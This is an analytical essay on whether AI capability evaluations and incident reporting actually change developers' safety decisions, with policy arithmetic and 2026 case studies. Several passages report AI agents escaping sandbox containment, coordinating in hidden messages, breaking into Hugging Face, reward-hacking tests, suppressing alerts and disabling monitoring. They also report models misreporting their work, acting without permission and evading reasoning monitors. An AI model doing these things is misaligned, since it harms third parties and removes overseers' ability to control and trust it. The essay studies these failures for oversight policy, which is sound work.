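The largest estimated increase with the AI of 2025 was for phishing. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, so the score can't have contributed much to that estimate. The simulated experts attributed the increase to AI's known ability to research targets and write personalised emails. They may well be right, but they could have reached the same conclusion without the benchmark.

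An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), used Cybench scores to estimate only one quantity, the chance that an attacker succeeds in creating malware. It concluded that the models of the time helped slightly. This narrow claim is easier to check because researchers could run an uplift study on that one step.

The loss in dollars here is a level 1 score multiplied by expert judgement, so it isn't outcome-level evidence, though it can look like it. Murray and colleagues' main argument for publishing such uncertain numbers is still a good one. People who disagree about the yearly number of ransomware attempts can look for data, whereas they have little to discuss if they disagree about whether a risk is "moderate". The danger is that a developer or regulator might quote the final figure without the table of inputs.

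The model also leaves out two things that a release decision would need to consider: defenders responding with better tools of their own, and the effect of safeguards. The team suggests that a future version could multiply the result by the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access to the AI, though someone would have to measure or guess that chance too.

### Calibrating cheap tests against a few trials

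In biology, SecureBio proposes replacing some of this judgement with measurement. A benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and much less to run again, while a large enough laboratory trial costs millions. Researchers might manage one trial a year, but developers release models far more often. SecureBio would therefore use a few good trials to find "correlates of uplift", which are cheap tests whose results track the uplift measured in trials, and run those tests on every new model. The term comes from vaccine research, where an easily measured immune response can stand in for protection against disease.

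A trial's records are as useful for this as its final success rate, because they show where participants failed and whether the model misled them or helped them past an obstacle. Researchers can then look for benchmark questions about the same obstacle and check whether those questions distinguish models that help from models that don't. They could start with the Massachusetts trial by putting the participants' requests for DNA sequences to a newer model and having experts check the answers. Correct answers would be good evidence that this obstacle would no longer stop novices, but not that they would get past the next one.

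A reader commenting on SecureBio's proposal suggested a test that falls between a benchmark and a trial. Participants would write a laboratory protocol with or without a model's help, and a trained practitioner would then carry it out. This would separate the quality of the protocol from the skill of the person following it. As long as the protocol was for something harmless, researchers who grade written protocols could also compare their grades with a physical result.

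The main difficulty is statistical. One trial gives one point, and nobody can draw a line through one point. In this case it isn't even a point for a particular model, because participants could switch freely between models from three developers. A second trial would help only if its result was clearly different from the first. On a logarithmic scale, the interval from 0.74 to 2.62 implies a standard error of about 0.32. For two trials of that precision, the 95% margin on the difference is

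1.96 × √(0.32² + 0.32²) ≈ 0.89

which corresponds to a factor of about 2.4. The second trial would therefore have to find that its models made success about 3.5 times as likely (1.42 × 2.4) before anyone could be confident that they helped more than those of 2025. Calibration needs either larger trials or very large differences between models.

A calibrated test can also stop working. SecureBio points out that a model's usefulness can jump once it passes some level of ability, as happened with coding agents, and a line fitted to weaker models would not predict the jump. A new trial is therefore needed whenever models score well above the ones in the last trial. Developers would also have an incentive to lower the score without lowering the ability if the safeguards they needed depended on the score. Keeping some questions private would help with this.

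SecureBio adds that wrongly clearing a dangerous model is far worse than wrongly flagging a safe one. A cautious developer should therefore use the upper end of a trial's interval instead of its central estimate. For a new model that scores no higher than those of mid-2025 on a well-calibrated test, that would mean assuming that novices using it are 2.6 times as likely to succeed at a typical laboratory task, rather than 1.4 times.

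## Checking whether a result changes a decision

SecureBio's advice to plan for the worst plausible result depends on the assumption that missing a dangerous model does far more harm than restricting a harmless one. The difference can be so large that a developer should add safeguards whatever the score, in which case even an accurate test would not change that decision.

### An accurate test with no effect

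Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer tests 1,000 models and 100 of them are dangerous. The test has 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. It flags 90 of the dangerous models and misses 10. Of the 900 harmless models, it clears 720 and wrongly flags 180.

chance of danger after a high score = 90 ÷ (90 + 180) ≈ 33%

chance of danger after a low score = 10 ÷ (10 + 720) ≈ 1.4%

Before the test, the chance was 10% for every model, so the score should change the developer's beliefs a great deal, which is an effect at level 3.

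Whether it should also change what the developer does depends on the costs. Let needless safeguards on a harmless model cost 1 unit, and a missed dangerous model cost 100. If the chance of danger is p, leaving the safeguards off costs 100p on average, and adding them needlessly costs 1 − p. Safeguards are therefore worth having when

100p > 1 − p, or p > 1 ÷ 101 ≈ 1%

Both 33% and 1.4% are above that line, so the developer should add safeguards after either result. The test therefore has no effect at level 4, and its value is zero.

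If the sensitivity is 95% instead, the test misses only 5 dangerous models, and the chance that a low-scoring model is dangerous is 5 ÷ (5 + 720), or 0.7%. That is below the threshold, so the developer can leave the safeguards off low-scoring models.

| For 1,000 models | 90% sensitivity | 95% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Cost if every model gets safeguards | 900 | 900 |
| Cost if only models with high scores get them | 10 × 100 + 180 = 1,180 | 5 × 100 + 180 = 680 |

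With the weaker test, acting on the scores is worse than ignoring them. The break-even sensitivity is about 93%, and a developer that has never measured its test's sensitivity doesn't know whether it is above or below that figure.

Whether a score changes the decision depends on the estimated chance of danger before testing as well as on the test. At 90% sensitivity, the score affects the decision only if that starting estimate is between about 0.2% and 7.4%. Below that range, safeguards aren't justified even if the score is high, and above it they are justified even if the score is low. As models improve, the starting estimate rises, so a test can stop affecting the decision even though its accuracy hasn't changed.

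### Why a low score needs more support

In this example, acting on a high score requires little evidence, because the chance of danger was already 10% before the test, above the 1% threshold, and a false alarm carries a loss of only 1 unit. Acting on a low score requires much stronger evidence, because the result must bring that chance below 1%, and missing a real danger carries a loss of 100 units.

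Poor elicitation also affects low scores far more than high ones, because a model that gets a high score despite poor elicitation has still shown what it can do. Suppose that, even with the better test, there is a 10% chance that elicitation is so poor that the test misses any danger. The chance of danger after a low score would then rise from 0.7% to 2%, and the developer should add safeguards after all.

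Accuracy-level evidence can therefore justify adding safeguards after a high score, even if the accuracy is mediocre. To relax safeguards after a low score, a developer needs a very high measured sensitivity and evidence of good elicitation. A convincing rule-out argument could replace the sensitivity measurement.

The asymmetry weakens when the precaution causes a larger loss. If the only precaution were to cancel a useful model, at a loss of 40 units, the threshold would move to 40 ÷ 140, or about 29%, and a high score would barely justify cancelling.

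The "cannot rule out" standard governs how developers treat low scores. Under its policy in May 2025, Anthropic had to apply stricter safeguards if a model had reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to leave the safeguards off, which the arithmetic also supports. But "cannot rule out" doesn't define how small the remaining chance that the model has reached the threshold must be.

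Commercial pressure can influence the decision through that missing number, even if nobody tampers with the test. Safeguards cause delays and block customers, which hurts the developer, while most of the harm from a missed danger falls on other people. If the developer counted only a fifth of the total harm, a missed danger would count as 20 units instead of 100, and the line would rise to 1 ÷ 21, or 4.8%. The same low score, with its 1.4% chance of danger, would then be enough to release the model without safeguards.

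It also follows that a precautionary decision can be right even when the test result had no effect on it. Finding out whether the result mattered requires asking what the developer would have done if it had been different.

### Precautions planned before the result

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, stricter safeguards against misuse and theft that it had not used before. Anthropic had not determined whether the model needed them. Its trials with novices had found notable uplift, but its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, did not claim to know that the model was dangerous. He said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Safeguards at Anthropic* that it was "close enough that we can't rule it out."

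Anthropic's protections included classifiers for weapons-related requests, which took extra computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data could leave its systems, which would make it easier to catch someone stealing the model's very large files.

It is harder to tell how much the test results contributed. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company began implementing the standard in anticipation of future models, although its latest model at the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require it. By the time Opus 4 was ready, Anthropic had presumably already incurred much of the expense. It applied the standard to Opus 4 but not to Sonnet 3.7, which suggests that the results mattered, although the protections may not have been ready in time for Sonnet 3.7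 anyway.

Commercial pressure doesn't clearly discourage the decision to add safeguards to Opus 4 either. A company that wants to launch soon may find it quicker to add safeguards than to prove they are unnecessary. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if it later concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold. Reaching that conclusion should require considerably more evidence than adding them as a precaution did.

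OpenAI's precautionary ratings followed a similar pattern. In June 2025, it described the safeguards it was preparing as its models approached the High threshold in biology. In July, it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as High without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, and it did the same for GPT-5 in August. In December, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (2025), it was assuming that new models could pose a High risk and was strengthening its models for defensive cybersecurity. Two months later, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

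In both fields, OpenAI had planned for a model rated High before it gave any model that rating, so only a very convincing low score would have changed the outcome. The High ratings probably cost it few sales, because its framework lets it release such models with safeguards. A cautious rating also doesn't always lead to every safeguard, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed.

### Astra reaches Critical

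The decisions about Astra in August 2026 followed test results much more closely. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, states that the company had concluded the night before, based on expert assessments and evaluations from the previous few days, that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all the model's work as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

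Public pressure was also high because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks earlier. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down.

Comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an older and less capable model, helps separate the effect of the test results from that of the publicity. OpenAI faced the same publicity over both models that August. For models at least as capable as Sol, it required its new monitoring during reinforcement learning and during evaluations that involved tools. For Astra, after 7 August, it extended the requirement to every use of the model with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, so the extension was a meaningful expense. This extra requirement is the part of the response most plausibly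 due to the test results, although OpenAI might have been stricter with a newer model anyway.

By 1 September, OpenAI had confirmed the Critical rating. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen those flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, all disclosed between June and August. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led sessions, it broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and combined several flaws to take full control of a hardened operating system.

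This is much better evidence than a benchmark score, because the model did the kind of thing the threshold describes. Deciding whether the threshold has been met still takes some judgement, since it refers to "many" critical systems, but a false alarm is unlikely.

OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later. The results had changed when and how it released the model, but not whether it did. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got access first, and paying ChatGPT customers and developers were due to get it within days. Only a small group of trusted testers got the model's most powerful cyber capabilities.

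For the release, OpenAI also had to claim that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, and it relied on the weaker kind of evidence, a low failure rate in tests. On a set of jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules), Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who made ten attempts on Astra would have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Other layers, including classifiers and monitoring of high-risk accounts, might stop that person, so the whole system may fail less often than this, but the refusal rate can't show that the system is good enough.

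OpenAI also tempted both models to attack the systems around a test instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. However, the UK AI Security Institute, also using simulations, found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it depends on, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. A model can behave perfectly in one set of scenarios and worse than its predecessor in another, so a low failure rate supports a release only if the scenarios cover the ways a model could go wrong.

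OpenAI had commercial incentives in both directions. It lost time to the delay, but security teams, who are potential customers, can also learn from a Critical rating how capable the model is.

### One Astra withheld, the next one released

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update that "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned to launch the model in October.

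GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the original report, in The Wall Street Journal, did not identify the evaluations. The model did not always describe its actions accurately. It also sometimes continued without asking permission, or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. But it gave up on difficult tasks less often, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was hard to balance persistence against staying within limits. The change would have looked like an improvement on a test that measured only task completion.

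Withholding a model is expensive, and OpenAI was competing with Anthropic, which had released Claude Opus 5.5 six days earlier, so the results probably had a substantial influence on the decision. But OpenAI was also under public pressure to be cautious. It had halted some training the week before after another incident, its chief executive had just backed calls for slower development, and its annual developer conference was the next day. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, so OpenAI still had a flagship model to sell while it withheld the update. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the same scores would have stopped the release if there had been less pressure, because the two evaluations and their pass marks aren't public.

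OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November makes the missing pass mark more important. In the system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Accurate reporting was one of the areas where GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests was better at evading the monitoring of its written reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores may mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects evaluations to become more misleading over time.

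One good explanation would be that GPT-6.2 Astra was much better than GPT-6.1 Astra at staying within its limits and that its omissions were less serious. Readers would need both models' scores on the same evaluations to check this. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the launch came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The timing doesn't show that OpenAI lowered its standard for release, but readers could have settled the question if OpenAI had published that standard.

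Some smaller decisions are easier to trace to a test. OpenAI found that the new models resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra, and adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. In another test, GPT-6.2 Astra exploited recent browser flaws to run code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Because of the models' cyber abilities, OpenAI tightened the default limits on riskier security requests and acknowledged that this made them less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. In these cases the company named a result, changed a safeguard and accepted a drawback, which is reasonable level 4 evidence, though it doesn't show that the new limits are strict enough.

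### Rules that changed near the threshold

A developer can also change the rule that connects a result to an action. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define the ASL-4 standard by the time it reached ASL-3. It released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without publicly defining ASL-4, and said it had ruled out the need for it. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* criticises this as a broken promise. A company spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, and pointed to an October 2024 revision that had changed how the standards work.

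The revision came seven months before the release, so Anthropic is less likely to have written it to let this model through. A company can also judge that a model lacks an ability without having written the safeguards that the ability would require. But without the original promise, Anthropic would have had no published standard to apply if the tests had shown that Opus 4 needed ASL-4. It would have had to choose one when it had the strongest commercial reason to be lenient.

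OpenAI added its clause about relaxing safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model in April 2025, three months before it first rated a model High. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*, published by AI News, describes the clause as a response to growing competitive pressure. OpenAI has since described facing that pressure. InfoCom reports that the company paused training in 2026, which hurt its competitive position, without knowing whether other developers were applying comparable standards.

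OpenAI announced the current rewrite of its framework on 18 August 2026, eleven days after it said it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. It said that risks during training and testing grow with a model's abilities, so it needed an approach that went beyond the existing framework. The changes it described at the time, such as wider monitoring and stronger isolation, tightened its precautions. Like adding safeguards after a high score, such changes need less justification than loosening precautions would.

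*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over whether OpenAI still has the team that assesses these risks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains.

A developer could make such changes easier to judge by applying both the old and the new rule to its latest model and publishing both results. If the two rules led to the same safeguards, the timing of the change would matter little. If only the old rule would have delayed the release, the developer would have to explain what it had learned, other than the model's score, that made the old rule wrong. SB 53 already requires large developers to publish a justification when they materially change a framework, and that justification could include this comparison.

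## Checking against incidents and use after release

A claim that a model's risk is acceptable is partly a prediction about what will happen once people use the model. The EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 both require developers to record some of what happens. Those records could show that a prediction was wrong, but they omit much of the information needed to judge the tests behind it.

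### Monitoring and incident reports under the Code

Under Measure 3.5 of the European Commission's safety chapter, signatories must monitor a model after release for signs that its risk may no longer be acceptable. They must gather information about its capabilities, propensities, affordances "and/or" effects, so a signatory can leave out the effects here too. They must take into account a list of suggested methods, including bug bounties, anonymous reporting channels and searches of forums and known malware for signs of misuse, but no single method is compulsory. Tracking users who break the rules and the incidents that follow is the most useful of these methods for checking a safety claim, because it connects a use of the model to a consequence.

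Commitment 9 covers serious incidents. The deadline for the first report depends on the harm, and runs from the day the developer learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for an infringement of fundamental rights.

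A reasonable suspicion that the model led to the harm is enough to start the reporting period. The first report must give the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model and the developer's response. The root-cause analysis and any related patterns, such as near misses, can come later. The developer must update its report at least every four weeks until the case is resolved, then file a final report within 60 days.

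The root-cause analysis covers the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed, but it doesn't have to include the developer's earlier test results. The AI Office would have to compare the incident report with the Model Report to learn whether those tests missed the danger.

Measure 7.6 requires a developer to repeat the full risk assessment and update the Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risk no longer holds. Examples of such grounds include a serious incident or near miss, which can involve "a similar model". One company's incident could therefore force a competitor to re-examine its own justification. The developer must complete the update within "a reasonable amount of time", with no fixed number of days, although it must report a cyberattack within five days.

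### Critical safety incidents in California

SB 53 covers far fewer events. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

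Only the deception category can apply before anyone has been hurt, so only it could give early warning that a test had missed something. It excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

Developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The office's form has four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Members of the public can also file reports, but the office has to review only those from developers.

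The reports are exempt from public-records requests. From 1 January 2027, the California Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary of anonymised, aggregated information. *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, the office's entry in the state register, lists that date for the first summary and shows none filed yet, so California has no official count of incidents. Because the summaries will be anonymised, readers may learn that several incidents happened but be unable to check what the models' system cards had claimed.

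A reader judging a test from any of these records would want to know how often people used the model, what would have happened without it, and whether the model caused the harm.

| Record | Count of uses | Comparison | Attribution of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring under the Code | Not required, though logs could supply it | Not required | Only if the developer follows misuse through to its consequences |
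| Serious-incident report under the Code | None | None | Chain of events and root-cause analysis |
| Updated Model Report | A description of use, with no count required | Estimated risk with safeguards and with the model fully elicited | A revised risk analysis |
| SB 53 incident report | None | None | A short statement and the reasons the incident qualifies |
| SB 53 yearly summary | None | None | None required |

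### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards, as good elicitation requires, and relied on isolation from the internet to contain them. The agents escaped, shared information through an unauthorised message board and broke into Hugging Face while looking for solutions to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

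According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face reported that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently related to hacking tests, and that its other customer-facing models and datasets were unaffected. The agents also got into environments belonging to users of other services.

OpenAI had several earlier warnings. An agent first reached the internet on 26 May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. After an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed testing. The main intrusion into Hugging Face began on 11 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped it without OpenAI's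 help and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised the decisive alert on 19 July, and the company connected it to the intrusion the next day.

Earlier evaluations had also detected the tendency behind the attack. METR had found in June that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often, and OpenAI identifies cheating as a main cause of the July breach. Outsiders had no published safety claim to check for the unreleased model, because SB 53 doesn't require a transparency report until a developer deploys a model. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to this model and found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more frequent, and that training had rewarded them.

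For GPT-5.6 Sol, at least, the weak point was OpenAI's response to the test results more than the accuracy of the tests. Despite evidence of cheating, OpenAI did not put in place containment strong enough for models that cheat. California goes further and alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). That is harder to establish from the warnings alone, because an account of a single incident doesn't include the alerts that staff were right to dismiss. If staff had received 500 similar alerts and 499 had been harmless, the decision on 27 June would look quite different from one made after two alerts.

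The breach did refute one claim, that the isolated environment would contain the agents. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, but the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. A safeguard can pass every test its designers think of and still fail against a capable model that has days to look for another way out.

The evaluation itself also caused harm, which lowers the value of having run it. It might still have been worth running if it led to safeguards that prevented a worse attack after release, but the incident can't show whether it did.

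### Did either law require a report?

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concludes that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the breach, because nobody was killed or injured and the harm wasn't catastrophic. KQED adds that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

The exclusion is narrower than that, because it applies to an evaluation designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI's was designed to measure hacking. The state could argue that the agents' hidden messages subverted OpenAI's controls, and that a cyberattack lasting several days without human direction demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to pass a test, not to deceive the company. KQED's conclusion may well be right, but the statute is more open to argument than KQED's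 article suggests.

The Code's wording fits the breach better. A cyberattack falls under the five-day deadline, and OpenAI knew of its models' involvement by 20 July, so a first report would have been due by 25 July. Commitment 9 applies along the "entire model lifecycle", which should include testing. But the Commission could not enforce the AI Act's duties until 2 August, when its powers began. KQED reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. Those could include the AI Office, but this isn't clear from the statement.

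A report filed on 25 July would probably have badly understated the attack, because early accounts suggested that one or two agents were involved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) later found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly and about 1,200 had used the message board. Their finding, published on 26 August, comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* and is reported in Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The three investigators spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. The Code's four-weekly updates are meant to correct such early errors. Under SB 53, a developer "may" amend its first report but doesn't have to.

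### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights and built more isolated test environments. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* post. These changes were substantial, and OpenAI attributes them partly to the incident and partly to Astra's abilities, so they are good evidence that the incident affected its decisions.

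Evidence that the changes would prevent another breach is more mixed. OpenAI found that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. But during the investigation, the company had used hindsight to make its monitor better at catching this type of behaviour. If the current monitor includes those improvements, the result shows that it can catch the July incident, which is much easier than catching one nobody has seen.

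OpenAI also made a proper comparison, using a new evaluation of how often a model tries to compromise the systems around the hacking test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. This suggests that the July behaviour may be a poor guide to what ordinary customers would see. It is less reassuring about future tests, because developers sometimes have to remove protections to find out what a model can do.

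OpenAI's internal records also supplied something that the legal reports don't require, a count of the occasions on which nothing happened. The hacking test had 898 tasks, of which 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. A task that no model had solved was therefore

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

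times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved. A list of the discussed tasks alone could not have shown this. It also points to a specific remedy, and OpenAI is now training models to ask for clarification or stop when a task seems impossible.

A later incident offers a rough check on the new safeguards. The state's complaint, as IBTimes UK describes it, alleges that on 20 September an agent escaped its test environment during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, whereas in July detection had taken 11 days after the agents regained internet access. But the complaint says the September run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. Under the rules OpenAI announced in August, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false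 alarm. Either OpenAI didn't class this alert as one of the most severe, or its staff didn't follow the rule. The company halted more training afterwards.

Faster detection helps only while the monitoring works. In October, OpenAI reported that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. This happened outside an evaluation, so it is closer to SB 53's deception category than the July breach was. To qualify, it would still have to involve deception and materially increase catastrophic risk. Any report to the state would be confidential.

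### Counting the other incidents

Anthropic's models also entered the systems of three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. As with OpenAI, an earlier test had given Anthropic some evidence that a model could escape containment. KQED reports that in April a researcher challenged an early version of Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did so and also found a way to reach the wider internet. SB 53 would not require Anthropic to report such intrusions unless someone was hurt, the damage was enormous or a model had deceived its developer.

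California's complaint against OpenAI mentions further incidents, some involving Australian government websites and the Wikimedia Foundation. According to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 cases of losing control of its agents by the time of the lawsuit but had told investigators about more than 80. The larger figure isn't a count of successful attacks. *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports the attorney general's complaint that OpenAI failed to provide detailed information on dozens of these cases.

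Even a complete list of 80 escapes would not give a rate without the number of test runs. Eighty escapes in 100,000 runs would be a hundred times as frequent as 80 in ten million. The total could also rise because OpenAI ran more tests or improved its monitoring, so a company that looks harder for incidents can appear more dangerous than one that doesn't look. When KQED published its article, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers to have disclosed containment failures, which is weak evidence that their competitors had none.

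### Harm in ordinary use

The incidents above involve models under test or inside a company. Claims about released models depend more on what happens when customers use them, and the main difficulty there is attributing harm to the model. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists cases that include a $25.6 million financial scam and help with planning attacks using explosives. At least eight states are suing OpenAI over alleged harm from ChatGPT, including dangerous medical advice. British Columbia has sued over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

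A scam of that size would count as serious harm to property under the Code, with a 15-day reporting deadline. It is less than 3% of SB 53's $1 billion threshold, so California's incident reports are unlikely to include the harms that are common enough to estimate a rate from.

A report of harm also doesn't show that the harm would have been avoided without the model. Suppose a million people use a chatbot, and 1% of people are defrauded each year anyway. About 10,000 users would be defrauded even if the chatbot had no effect. If the chatbot raised the rate to 1.1%, there would be 11,000 victims, and no one could tell from their reports which 1,000 were additional. To find the effect, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who didn't use the chatbot. For a single crime, investigators can at least study the conversations and ask whether the model supplied something the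 offender lacked.

### When an incident counts against a safety claim

One incident can disprove a claim that something cannot happen. Most safety claims are about probability, so an incident usually makes them less credible without disproving them. Say that a developer puts the yearly chance of a serious attack at 1%, while its critics put it at 50%, and an outsider is 90% confident in the developer's figure. If an attack happens within the year, the outsider's confidence should fall to

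(0.9 × 0.01) ÷ (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 15%

Nobody could do this calculation if the developer had only called the attack "unlikely".

A lack of incidents is weak evidence about rare harms, as with the reference models in the Code's Appendix 2, and incomplete reporting makes it weaker still. Under the same assumptions as there, if each incident has a chance d of coming to light, T years with no reports rule out only rates above about

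3 ÷ (T × d) a year

If a model has been on the market for six months with no reported incidents, perfect reporting would rule out more than six incidents a year. If only one incident in three comes to light, roughly the share of OpenAI's cases that had become public, the limit rises to 18. Neither limit is much help in judging the risk of a catastrophe that might happen once in a century. The same reasoning is more useful for common harms. If a developer expected 100 cases of fraud a month and would normally detect half of them, a month with no detected cases would be strong evidence that its estimate was too high.

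Neither calculation measures whether evaluation reduces harm. If a test leads a developer to block a dangerous use, the prevented attack never appears in an incident database. Incidents could fall because tests improved, because defenders fixed more software flaws, or because criminals moved to a competitor's model. They could also rise even if testing helped, if the number of users grew quickly enough. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare similar models or periods with different amounts of testing, and count uses as well as harms.

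## Choosing what level of evidence a rule should require

No developer can yet show that its evaluations prevent harm, so a rule that required such proof before release would amount to a ban. Accepting any properly run test would stop very few releases. Most proposals fall between these two standards and differ mainly in what should happen when evidence is missing.

### Declare the assumptions, or stop

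Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, make the strictest proposal. They point out that anyone who treats a low score as a sign of safety relies on at least three assumptions:

- the testers thought of every way the model could cause harm;
- a model that fails the test task couldn't do the dangerous task by some other route;
- the testers drew out the model's full ability.

Forecasts about the next model need more assumptions, such as the assumption that warning signs will appear well before the danger does. Barnett and Thiergart would require developers to publish and justify all their assumptions, and to have outside experts review them. If the justification was inadequate, developers would have to stop development, even if no test had found a problem. They could still run tests that relied on unjustified assumptions, but could not cite them as evidence of safety.

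The companion paper *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations can establish that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of software flaws of a common type. Another team then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% in one attempt and 100% in several attempts. A developer with a threshold of 50% would have cleared the model based on the first result.

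The best reply is that a rule about misuse only needs the limit of what attackers could get out of a model, not the model's true upper limit. Testers who can fine-tune a model may outperform attackers who can only chat with it, although that advantage disappears if someone steals the weights. Barnett and Thiergart accept this argument in principle but doubt that current tests are good enough even for misuse.

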